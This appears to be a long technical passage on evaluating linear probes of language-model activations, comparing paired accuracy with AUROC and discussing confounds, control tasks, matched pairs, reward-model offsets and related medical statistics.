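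With more examples than this, whether a separating plane exists depends on the labels. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) describes a sharp boundary, for large logistic models, between data that a plane can separate and data that it can't. The boundary depends on the number of dimensions per example and the strength of the signal. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) identifies a range in which these two factors together produce separation, although neither would alone. Perfect separation of the training data is therefore not a clean measure of signal, even when there are more examples than dimensions.

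The Fisher discriminant can also overfit. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to each entry on its diagonal. As λ shrinks toward zero, the discriminant's direction approaches that of the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to all the variation within each class of the training set. All training inputs with the concept then get the same score, and all those without it get a different one. This perfect separation depends on which inputs were sampled. The probes that did best on held-out data had λ near the average variance per dimension.

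Even several examples per dimension can be too few. Bhandari and colleagues calculate that if the true variance were 1 in every direction, a covariance matrix estimated from 20,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions would show variances from 0.37 to 1.94 along its main axes. Inverting the matrix then gives too much weight to directions whose variance was underestimated. When they increased the training set for Llama-3.2-3B from 20,000 to 1.22 million examples, the Fisher discriminant's test AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.61.

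Logistic regression avoids the inverse, but separable training data affect it too. Without a penalty on the weights, the fit keeps improving as they grow, and their direction tends toward that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that this boundary may tilt away from the direction along which truth varies if another feature overlaps with that direction.

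### Held-out data and random labels

Testing a probe on held-out data reveals overfitting to the labels of individual training inputs. If each input's label is set by its own coin toss, a probe can fit the training set perfectly but will average an AUROC of 0.5 on new inputs. This test doesn't detect memorisation of something that recurs in both sets.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for how well a probe can memorise words. The paper trains probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word is given one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can predict the tags on held-out sentences only by recognising words it saw in training. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

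| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real tags, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Giving each occurrence of a word its own random tag would have hidden this, because neither probe could then have predicted the tags in new sentences.

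Control tasks can change how we interpret a high score. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's base form (*walk* for *walked*) and for its inflection, such as past tense. In early layers, linear probes for English predicted the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy, but their selectivity was near zero. Probes for inflection had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6.

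Random labels used as a control must preserve the real labels' correlation with any confound a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a hidden state will lead to success on a task. Success rates varied with the state's position, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position. Probes trained on the real labels outperformed this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

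However, selectivity depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially. If accuracy had depended only on the probe, changing the activations should have made no difference.

A more serious limit is that high selectivity does not rule out confounds. Randomizing the labels breaks their link to the concept, but also their link to anything that accompanies the concept. If topic correlates with truth in the data, a probe that detects topic instead of truth will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nonetheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

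### The same model on different populations

An AUROC depends on the population of inputs as well as the model. The ten invented questions at the start gave an AUROC of 0.55 when all the answers were pooled. Without changing the model, the direction or any of the 20 scores, a researcher can raise the AUROC to 1 by taking the true answers only from questions 6 to 10 and the false answers only from questions 1 to 5. The reverse selection gives 0.

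Marks and Tegmark studied statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated clearly within the "larger than" set and within the "smaller than" set, but in opposite directions. A direction learned from one set would therefore tend to label true statements in the other as false, and false ones as true. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along a common direction.

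The ranking of probes can also change with the population. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on one trivia dataset, TriviaQA, and tested them on another, PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. For Qwen2.5-3B, the mean difference's AUROC rose from 0.54 on TriviaQA's validation questions to 0.67 on PopQA, while the neural network's fell from 0.79 to 0.57. Part of the change may come from the labels, because the models asked for clarification more often on PopQA and the scoring counted those replies as wrong.

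In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two unfamiliar datasets. Those two datasets contained no harmless prompts and the threshold was fixed, so the figures don't show how well the probes would have ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones. The scores may have shifted together while malicious prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones.

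### Separation with no shift at all

Changing the population can also produce separation when the concept has no effect. Suppose a researcher building a truth probe collects true statements about cities and false statements about animals. Along some direction, truth doesn't affect the score, but statements about cities score 3 on average and statements about animals score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 within each topic.

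Subtracting a random false statement's score from a random true statement's score gives a difference that averages 3, with a standard deviation of √2. The difference is positive with probability Φ(3/√2), so the AUROC is 0.98. A threshold at 1.5 labels 93% of the statements correctly. New statements from the same two sources give the same results. Replacing the labels with random ones removes any systematic difference between the two classes for the probe to detect.

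Matched pairs give a different answer. "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Peru" are both about a city, so both score around 3. Any difference between them comes from incidental wording and is as likely to be negative as positive. The same holds for pairs about animals:

| | True cities against false animals | Matched pairs on both topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score minus average false score | 3 | 0 |
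| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Paired accuracy | not defined | 50% |

Unless complete pairs balance the topics, the mean difference points from animals to cities. Prompt format can confound the difference in the same way, including in probes for whether a model is being tested.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes had classified nearly all the original prompts correctly, but they classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones as benign. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of rewritten prompts from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as benign. Much of the separation therefore came from how the malicious prompts were phrased.

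Harm could still shift the scores despite this result, because a score can drop and remain above the threshold. The score nearly always dropped for the 8% to 37% of prompts that ended up on the benign side. Wang and colleagues report classifications instead of paired accuracy, so the size of the shift in the other pairs is unknown.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, also achieved most of the probes' accuracy on the original datasets, usually exceeding 95%. In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace found an AUROC of about 0.9 or more for harmful prompts in a version of Olmo 3 7B close to its random starting weights, before it could have learned what harm is. After they had the test prompts reworded, early versions of the model scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

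### From a readable label to a represented concept

A high held-out AUROC supports the claim that the kind of rule tested can predict the label from activations on inputs drawn in the same way. This is useful for monitoring because the rule applies to single inputs, which is how a monitor receives them. However, even a rule with a good AUROC can produce many false alarms when the target is rare.

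Concluding from separation that the model represents the concept requires further premises. One is that the rule separating the classes tracks the concept rather than something correlated with it in this population. Matched pairs test this, as does a population in which the suspected correlate is equally common in both classes.

The activations must also predict the outcome better than obvious features of the input do. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory system and user instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose, and trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Fisher-type probe reached 97% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%. A classifier without activations reached 80% using only the type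 of conflict, the wording of each instruction, and which came from the system and which from the user. The activations therefore added 17 points over this classifier, much less than the 47-point gap between the probe and shuffled labels. The mean difference reached 81%, one point more than the classifier.

Some of the 17 points may still come from the text, because the simpler classifier didn't have access to the task in the prompt and couldn't learn that a wording matters more in one conflict than in another. The mean difference and the Fisher-type direction were also nearly orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of 0.02 averaged across layers, so accuracy alone doesn't justify calling either one the model's direction for this choice.

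If "represents" implies that the model uses the information, Belinkov's warning applies, and a probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that the model represents something. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions that a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

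Pimentel and colleagues defend probes by rejecting part of this demand. They argue that probing estimates how much information the activations carry about a label. On this view, a better probe gives a closer estimate, so there is no reason to prefer a weak one, and no real difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode it. The account is consistent, but it also implies that the activations contain no more information than the text. They accept this and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Linear probes offer a rough definition. Each later layer of a model begins by taking dot products with its (rescaled) input, so a property that can be read with a dot product is at least in a form that the model could use.

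Probes can also find what a search for one shared shift would miss, as they did with negated statements in the base models described earlier.

The failures on new data don't mean that all probes learn shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues paired correct and wrong answers equally often with "True" and "False", so that an answer's length, style or topic couldn't predict the labels. Across three models and two unfamiliar datasets, probes trained on these labels did better than conventional probes, which were trained on correct and wrong answers, in five of six cases. The exception was Gemma on TriviaQA, where the conventional probes had an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.76. For Gemma on PopQA, the probes trained on the new labels led by 0.65 to 0.54. The two kinds of probe also read different token positions, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

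Marks and Tegmark make the strongest case that a probe can track the concept itself. They trained probes on simple statements about one subject and tested them on other subjects and sentence forms. In some of the datasets, truth was at odds with the probability of the text, an obvious alternative for a probe to track. For negated statements about cities, truth correlated at −0.63 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe that tracked probability would tend to misclassify them. Marks and Tegmark report that their probes carried over between datasets and that changing activations along the directions they found could make a model treat false statements as true.

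## How a consistent difference can exist without separation

The example of true cities and false animals produced separation with no shift. The ten questions at the start showed that the reverse can also happen, with every pair shifting the same way while the two populations stay almost completely mixed. How much separation a shift produces depends on how large it is relative to the spread of the content offsets, and on whether another direction or a more complicated rule can separate the populations despite those offsets.

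### Offsets and shifts along one direction

For pair i, write oᵢ for the midpoint of the two scores and sᵢ for the shift. Then

score with the concept = oᵢ + sᵢ/2,

score without the concept = oᵢ − sᵢ/2.

Any two scores have a midpoint and a gap, so describing a pair this way requires no assumptions. The midpoint is the pair's content offset, and the gap is its shift. Question 3 in the opening table has scores of 22 and 23, so its offset is 22.5 and its shift is 1.

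Now suppose that the offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation c, and that the shifts follow another with mean m and standard deviation s, independently of the offsets. Subtracting one partner's score from the other's cancels the offset and leaves sᵢ, so

paired accuracy = P(sᵢ > 0) = Φ(m/s).

The ratio m/s is the paired effect size defined earlier. The spread of the offsets, c, doesn't appear in the formula at all.

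The AUROC compares inputs from different pairs. Subtracting the score of pair j's member without the concept from the score of pair i's member with it gives

(oᵢ − oⱼ) + (sᵢ + sⱼ)/2.

The average of this difference is still m. Its variance is 2c² from the two offsets plus s²/2 from the two half-shifts, so

AUROC = Φ(m/√(2c² + s²/2)).

With m = 1 and s = 0.5, the matched-pair differences stay equally consistent as c grows, but the two classes become harder to separate. The last column gives Φ(m/(2√(c² + s²/4))), the accuracy of the best single threshold when the two classes are equally common.

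| Spread of offsets, c | Paired accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 0.75 | 69% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 0.53 | 52% |

Collecting more pairs doesn't change the bottom row. With 10,000 pairs, a researcher would know the average shift to within a standard error of 0.005 and could be certain the shift was real. The AUROC would still be 0.53, because how much the two populations overlap doesn't depend on the number of pairs sampled.

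In the top row the AUROC is higher than the paired accuracy, so pairing doesn't always make the task easier. A comparison between partners depends on a single shift, which is occasionally negative, while a comparison between inputs from different pairs averages two shifts, so a large one can make up for a small one. Pairing helps only when c is greater than s/2, or equivalently when partners' scores are positively correlated. If ρ is that correlation, the number inside Φ for the AUROC is √(1 − ρ) times the number for paired accuracy. At c = 1, ρ is 0.88, so the number is 2 for paired accuracy and 0.69 for the AUROC. A researcher with complete pairs can therefore use ρ to estimate how much of a high paired accuracy will remain without the pairing.

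If offsets and shifts are jointly normal but correlated, the scores of one class spread out more and those of the other spread out less. These changes in variance cancel, so the AUROC stays the same. If the scores are far from normal, the formulas that use Φ no longer give the right percentages, but the classes still overlap heavily when the offsets are large and the shift is small.

Small datasets add a further complication. An AUROC computed from N complete pairs makes N² comparisons, and N of them are between partners. It therefore equals

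(1/N) × paired accuracy + (1 − 1/N) × AUROC between different pairs.

This is why the ten questions had an AUROC slightly above 0.5, although comparisons between different questions did no better than chance.

### A better direction

Two classes can separate poorly along the mean difference but well along another direction. Suppose an activation has two entries and the concept adds exactly (1, 0.3) to it for every input. Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently. Every pair has the same difference vector, so all this variance comes from the content. Paired accuracy along the mean difference is 100%, and the cosine between any two difference vectors is 1.

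Along the mean difference, the class means are 1.04 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 9.58. The classes are therefore only 0.11 standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of 0.53. The Fisher discriminant, which corrects the mean difference for variation within each class, is

(1/100, 0.3/0.01) = (0.01, 30).

The class means are 3.0 standard deviations apart along this direction, and the AUROC is 0.98. Nearly all the separation comes from the second entry. The concept changes that entry less than it changes the first, but content hardly changes it. Braun describes the same pattern, in which activations overlap considerably along the line between the class means but a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

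The general condition uses the mean difference Δμ and the within-class covariance Σ:

D² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ.

D is the distance between the class means along the Fisher discriminant, measured in standard deviations. If both classes are normal with covariance Σ, the highest AUROC that any classifier, linear or nonlinear, can reach is Φ(D/√2). Medical statisticians use the same idea to combine several diagnostic measurements into one score. Schisterman, Faraggi and Reiser study how factors such as a patient's characteristics affect the linear combination with the highest AUROC in *Adjusting the generalized ROC curve for covariates*.

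When the entries vary independently, D² is the sum of each entry's squared shift divided by its variance. In the example, that is 1/100 + 0.09/0.01 = 9.01. Small contributions can add up. If 1,000 independent entries each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, each entry alone has an AUROC of 0.53, but D² is 10 and the best combination has an AUROC of 0.99. Activations have thousands of entries, so a linear probe has many chances to find a combination of entries that varies little with the content. However, the entries of real activations are correlated, and a probe needs enough data to estimate how they vary.

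D stays small when content varies widely in every direction that the concept affects. If the second entry in the example also had a variance of 100, D would be 0.10 and no rule could reach an AUROC above 0.53.

The difference vectors are all (1, 0.3) whether the second entry has a variance of 0.01 or 100, so a researcher who keeps only the differences can't tell a good direction from a bad one. Let C be the covariance of the pairs' midpoints and S the covariance of their difference vectors. If midpoints and differences are independent, Σ = C + S/4. The best direction for telling the classes apart is then (C + S/4)⁻¹Δμ, while the best direction for ordering partners is S⁻¹Δμ. Both use the same mean difference, but only the first depends on the spread of the content.

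### When no rule works well

Sometimes no better direction exists. Suppose an activation is a single number. Without the concept, it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K, depending on the content. The concept adds exactly 1, so with the concept the activation ranges from 1 to K + 1.

A comparison within a pair is always correct. But an input that scores 4 could have content worth 4 without the concept, or content worth 3 with it, and both are equally likely. The same is true of every score from 1 to K, so any rule is right about half of those inputs. Only scores of 0 and K + 1 give the answer away. Each class has a share 1/(K + 1) of its inputs at its own giveaway score, so the best possible accuracy is

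1/(K + 1) + ½ × K/(K + 1) = ½ + 1/(2(K + 1)).

This is 55% when K is 9 and 50.5% when K is 99. The limit applies to neural networks as well as thresholds, because the two classes contain the same values.

The best threshold for the ten questions is also 55% accurate, but they don't have this limit. Every false answer's score in that table is a multiple of 11, and every true answer's score is one more than a multiple of 11. Checking whether each score is divisible by 11 would therefore label all 20 answers correctly. Low accuracy with a single threshold doesn't rule out the possibility that a different kind of rule would work.

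Real activations have many more entries, and some may reveal the content. If a second entry equalled the offset exactly, a linear probe could learn to subtract it from the first, leaving only the effect of the concept. The evenly spaced example would apply to a whole activation only if the concept turned the activation for one content into the activation for another. An exact match would violate Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that no two texts produce the same activation. Near matches wouldn't, but a probe would need a great deal of data to learn a rule that tells them apart.

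In the offset model, a rough estimate of a text's content helps little when the shift is much smaller than the offsets. Suppose a probe can use the other entries to predict a share R² of the variance in the offsets, and that the concept doesn't affect the prediction. Subtracting the prediction reduces the spread of the offsets from c to c√(1 − R²). With m = 1, s = 0.5 and c = 10, predicting 90% of the variance raises the AUROC from 0.53 to only 0.59. Predicting 99% raises it to 0.75, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires about 99.8%.

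### Labels that only compare two answers

A statement is true or false on its own, but some labels apply only by comparison within a pair. When a person chooses the better of two answers to a prompt, "preferred" means better than the alternative, so a bad answer can be preferred to a terrible one.

Even a perfect measure of quality does worse when researchers pool such labels. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have quality 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard prompt have quality 3 and 2. The preferred answers are 9 and 3, and the rejected ones are 8 and 2. Paired accuracy is 100%, but the AUROC is 0.75 because the preferred 3 ranks below the rejected 8. The measure is correct for all four answers, but the pooled labels put a good answer in the rejected class because its competitor was slightly better.

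Developers use preferences like these to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which gives the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ on prompt x as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))),

where r is the score. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the first answer wins. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward model could therefore add 10 to every answer for one prompt and subtract 50 from every answer for another without changing how well it fits the preferences.

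Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call this a well-known under-specification in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduces a method for training language models on preferences without a separate reward model. They define two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best language model under the usual training objective. The missing constant therefore doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt, the main use of a reward model, but it matters when someone applies one threshold to answers from many prompts.

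Training a linear probe on preferences leaves a similar freedom, even though the probe has no separate constant for each prompt. If its weights are w, the loss depends only on w · (a⁺ − a⁻). Adding to w any vector perpendicular to all the difference vectors leaves the loss unchanged, but it shifts both scores in a pair by the same amount, which can vary from pair to pair. In the two-dimensional example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 10/3) both give every pair a difference of exactly 1, so they fit the preferences equally well, but their AUROCs are 0.53 and 0.98. Penalising the squared length of the weights doesn't solve the problem, because it favours the direction of the mean difference, whose AUROC is also 0.53.

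If people compare answers only within each prompt, the scores for each prompt include a separate unknown constant. Comparisons across prompts can supply the missing information about how these constants differ, though a single human judgement does so imprecisely. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows comparisons across prompts and recommends making them.

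*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses data with such links. One dataset contains 334 survey responses about immigration and 6,489 judgements of which of two responses expresses more fear. Each response appears in about 38 comparisons, and the comparisons connect all the responses, so a Bradley–Terry model can place them on one scale with a single unknown constant. This works because a person can sensibly judge which of any two responses is more fearful, whereas it is less clear what it would mean to prefer a poem about autumn to a correct answer in chemistry.

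An undetermined constant can still vary predictably across prompts. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of five language models and averaged their rewards. A linear model given only the prompt predicted 46% to 59% of the variance in one reward model's averages on held-out prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few answers each may push reward models toward a common scale, or that features such as refusals receive low scores on every prompt. Some of the predictable variation may also reflect real differences in how well language models answer different prompts.

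Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, compared reward scores with human ratings of individual answers. In one dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in scores from six reward models, but about 0% of the variance in the human ratings. Much of the scores' variation across prompts therefore had no counterpart in the ratings. The pairwise loss can't be the only cause, because three of the six models were trained on ratings of individual answers.

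When a threshold was set to keep the top 30% of answers in one half of another dataset, it kept 26% to 35% of answers in the other half. On the first dataset, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% of answers for five of the six models. Some of this increase may reflect better answers, since the answers in the two datasets came from different sources.

Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the offsets between prompts, but it can also remove useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the averages from separately generated answers, subtracted them, and again selected the top 30%. The order of answers within each prompt stayed the same, but the average human rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts in this dataset had better answers than others, and the offsets partly reflected that.

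Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one set of models to match both each prompt's average rating and the rating differences between its answers, and another set to match only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained only on differences were slightly more accurate at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

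### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have used matched pairs for decades. In a matched case–control study, they compare each person who has a disease with someone who doesn't but is similar in respects such as age and sex. The case-crossover design comes even closer to a minimal pair, because it compares a person just before an event with the same person at an earlier time. Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues (2015) apply this design to medicines and road accidents in *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies*.

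The standard analysis gives matched set n its own constant αₙ. For a person with measurements u, the log-odds of disease are αₙ + u · β, where β contains the effects that researchers want to estimate. They then take it as given that exactly one member of each set has the disease, and ask how likely it is to be the one who actually does. The constant cancels, and for matched pairs this likelihood is

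1/(1 + e^−(u₁ − u₀) · β),

where u₁ belongs to the person with the disease and u₀ to the matched person without it. As Avalos and colleagues show, fitting this model is the same as fitting an ordinary logistic regression to the differences, with no constant term. It is also the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear score.

Under the normal model above, this regression estimates S⁻¹Δμ, the best direction for ordering partners. An ordinary logistic regression on the pooled activations estimates Σ⁻¹Δμ. A researcher who trains a probe on difference vectors is therefore fitting it to order partners, even if the probe is later used to classify single inputs. The cancelled constants cause the same difficulty in medicine, where β measures how an exposure changes a person's odds of disease, but predicting whether a new person has the disease also requires a baseline.

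Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues, in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, object to ignoring the matching when computing an AUROC on matched data, because the result doesn't estimate the AUROC in the population of interest. They propose measuring how well a variable distinguishes cases from controls given the matching factors. Paired accuracy is a simple measure of this kind. Schauberger, Klug and Berger (2024), in *Random forests for the analysis of matched case–control studies*, note that matching can make cases and controls more alike in the data than they are in the population.

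The covariate-adjusted ROC curve is a broader solution. A covariate is a characteristic, such as age, that may affect a test's result. Janes and Pepe, in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, define the adjusted curve as the average of the test's ROC curves at each value of the covariate. If the covariate is age, each age gets its own threshold, set so that the false-alarm rate is the same at every age. For activations, the covariate can be the content of a text. If each content has a single matched pair, the area under the adjusted curve is exactly the paired accuracy.

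Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, illustrate the gap between pooled and adjusted curves with normal distributions. At any value of the covariate, the test result averages 0.25 higher in people with the disease, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. Each one-unit rise in the covariate raises the result by one unit, and the covariate has a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. These settings imply the following AUROCs:

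| Average value of the covariate | Adjusted AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in both groups | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 higher in people with the disease | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 higher in people without the disease | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The top row represents complete pairs, where the same contents appear with and without the concept. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez prove that in this case the pooled curve lies below the adjusted one if the curve at each covariate value is concave. The gap is small here only because the covariate varies little. Increasing its standard deviation to 3 would leave the adjusted AUROC at 0.72 and lower the pooled AUROC to 0.52.

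In the other two rows the covariate is associated with the disease, and pooling can exaggerate the test's accuracy or reverse its apparent direction. Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, therefore call adjustment for the matching factors essential. But the test can achieve its adjusted accuracy in practice only if the person using it knows the covariate and how healthy people with that value usually score. A doctor can look up the normal range for a patient's age, but no such table exists for the content of an arbitrary prompt.

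Agreement about which prompts have better answers can inflate pooled results for language models too. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 as a judge to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, then compared the scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 within prompts, because the scores and labels largely matched on which prompts had good answers overall. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The judge also used only about 20 different scores and often gave different answers to the same prompt the same score.

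### Shifts that change direction

Large offsets hide a shift that is present in every pair. But the shift itself is inconsistent if the concept raises the score for some contents and lowers it for others, as truth did for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in LLaMA-2-13B. If the concept adds 1 for half the contents and subtracts 1 for the rest, the mean shift is zero and paired accuracy is 50%. Removing the offsets wouldn't help, because a rule would still have to account for whether the concept raises or lowers the score for each content.

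The two problems produce different results. With large offsets, paired accuracy is high and the AUROC is low. With shifts that change direction, both are low when all the contents are pooled, but paired accuracy is close to 0% or 100% within each half. Low overall paired accuracy could also mean that the concept has no effect. To find out, researchers have to divide the pairs by context and test on new pairs.

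Another check is to compute the mean-difference direction separately from each half of the topics and measure how well the two directions agree. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) did this and found, in one model using the last token's activation, agreement of 0.86 for English, 0.71 for Hausa and 0.11 for Yoruba. The Yoruba figure gives little support to a common shift, though a real but weak shift could produce the same result if the estimates were noisy.

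*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small model in which the differences cancel exactly. The model reads a subject, such as France, and then an attribute, such as Paris. Before a final normalisation step, its activation at the attribute is the sum of a subject vector and an attribute vector. Subtracting the activation for the false statement "France, Beijing" from that for the true statement "France, Paris" therefore leaves the Paris vector minus the Beijing vector. Subtracting "China, Paris" from "China, Beijing" leaves the exact opposite. No direction can give both pairs a positive shift, so no linear rule can separate all the true statements from all the false ones at this stage.

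The activations still distinguish true from false statements, because the vectors for true statements are always shorter. Normalisation rescales every vector to length one, so it multiplies the shorter ones by a larger factor. A component that was the same size in every vector then becomes larger for true statements than for false ones, and a single threshold on it can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear separator exists after normalisation. In this model, the nonlinearity of normalisation turns differences that pointed in opposite directions into a shift that every pair shares.

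## Measuring both on the same data

Complete pairs are enough to measure both paired accuracy and population separability. Most of the work is in splitting the data correctly and checking more than one direction.

### A joint procedure

1. Split the data by topic, so that all pairs about a topic fall on the same side and partners stay together. Set aside some training topics for choosing the layer and other settings.
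2. Compute one direction from the training pairs, such as the mean difference, and keep it fixed.
3. Score both members of every test pair along that direction, and report paired accuracy and AUROC side by side.
4. Subtract each class's average from its scores and calculate the correlation between partners, ρ.
5. Train a linear rule on the pooled training activations, ignoring the pairing, and measure its AUROC on the same test inputs.

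Holding out whole topics tests whether the shift recurs on new content. Reporting the results for each topic also helps, because an average can hide topics in which the shift reverses. For confidence intervals, researchers should resample whole topics instead of single inputs, since inputs on the same topic aren't independent.

If the two classes have equal spread, ρ is the share of within-class score variance that comes from differences between pairs. It is exactly 1 for the ten questions at the start, where content accounts for all the variation within each class. When ρ is high, paired accuracy will overstate how well a single threshold works.

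The last step shows whether separation was absent or only hidden. In the earlier two-entry example it was only hidden, since the Fisher discriminant raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.98. The main combinations of results are:

| Paired accuracy | AUROC, fixed direction | AUROC, best linear rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The shift is large compared with the content offsets |
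| High | Near 0.5 | High | Content hid the separation along the fixed direction |
| High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Content varies too much wherever the concept has an effect, or the training set was too small |
| Near 50% | Near 0.5 | High | The label is readable, but not along the fixed direction |

A researcher can choose between the two explanations in the third row by training the rule on increasingly large samples. If its test AUROC is still rising at the full sample size, the researcher can't conclude from the data that separation is absent.

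The table has no row for a very high AUROC with paired accuracy near 50%, because complete pairs rule it out. Suppose the wrong member scores higher in two different pairs. Then at least one of the two comparisons across those pairs must also come out wrong. Otherwise the first true answer would outscore the second false one, which outscores the second true one, which outscores the first false one, which outscores the first true one, and that is a contradiction. Counting the errors this forces shows that if a share q of pairs is in the wrong order, the AUROC can't exceed

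1 − q²/2.

A paired accuracy of 50% therefore limits the AUROC to at most 0.875, and an AUROC of 0.98 guarantees a paired accuracy of at least 80%, so near-perfect separation on complete pairs implies a consistent shift. The true cities and false animals could have an AUROC of 0.98 with no shift only because they weren't complete pairs.

### Keeping partners together

Splitting each matched pair between the training and test sets can push a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy below chance, even when the representation is good. The classifier gives each test activation the label of the closest training activation. Partners share nearly all their content, so the closest one is usually the partner, which has the opposite label by design, and accuracy falls towards 0%.

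The three pairs in two dimensions from earlier show this on a small scale. With one activation held out at a time, the classifier mislabels all six. With whole pairs held out, it labels two of the six correctly, closer to the three expected from guessing. Reversing the predictions in the first case would give 100% accuracy, but only because the training set contained each test input's labeled partner, which a monitor would not have.

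The mean difference suffers too. Suppose the activations in pair k are xₖ + v/2 and xₖ − v/2, where xₖ is the pair's content, v is the effect of the concept, and the contents of all N pairs average to zero. The complete pairs give a mean difference of v. If a researcher leaves out only the member of pair k that has the concept, the mean difference becomes

v − xₖ/(N − 1).

The held-out activation contains xₖ, so its score along this vector falls by about ‖xₖ‖²/(N − 1). The score of a held-out activation without the concept rises by about the same amount. If the contents are ten times as long as v and there are 101 pairs, the average gap between the classes changes from ‖v‖² to −‖v‖². Activations with the concept then score lower on average than those without it, even though every pair shifts by exactly v.

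The same mistake tends to inflate accuracy when researchers sample several answers to each question from a model. Answers to the same question often share a label, since most answers to a hard question may be wrong and most answers to an easy one right. A classifier can then predict a test answer's label by identifying the question, if the training data includes other answers to it. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports results for splits that keep all answers to a question together and for splits that divide them between training and test data. Only the first kind of split tests the detectors on new questions.

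### Converting between paired and unpaired effect sizes

The correlation between partners also gives an exact link between the two effect sizes. If m is the average shift and σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each class, the unpaired effect size is m/σ. The shifts themselves have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

paired effect size = unpaired effect size / √(2(1 − ρ)).

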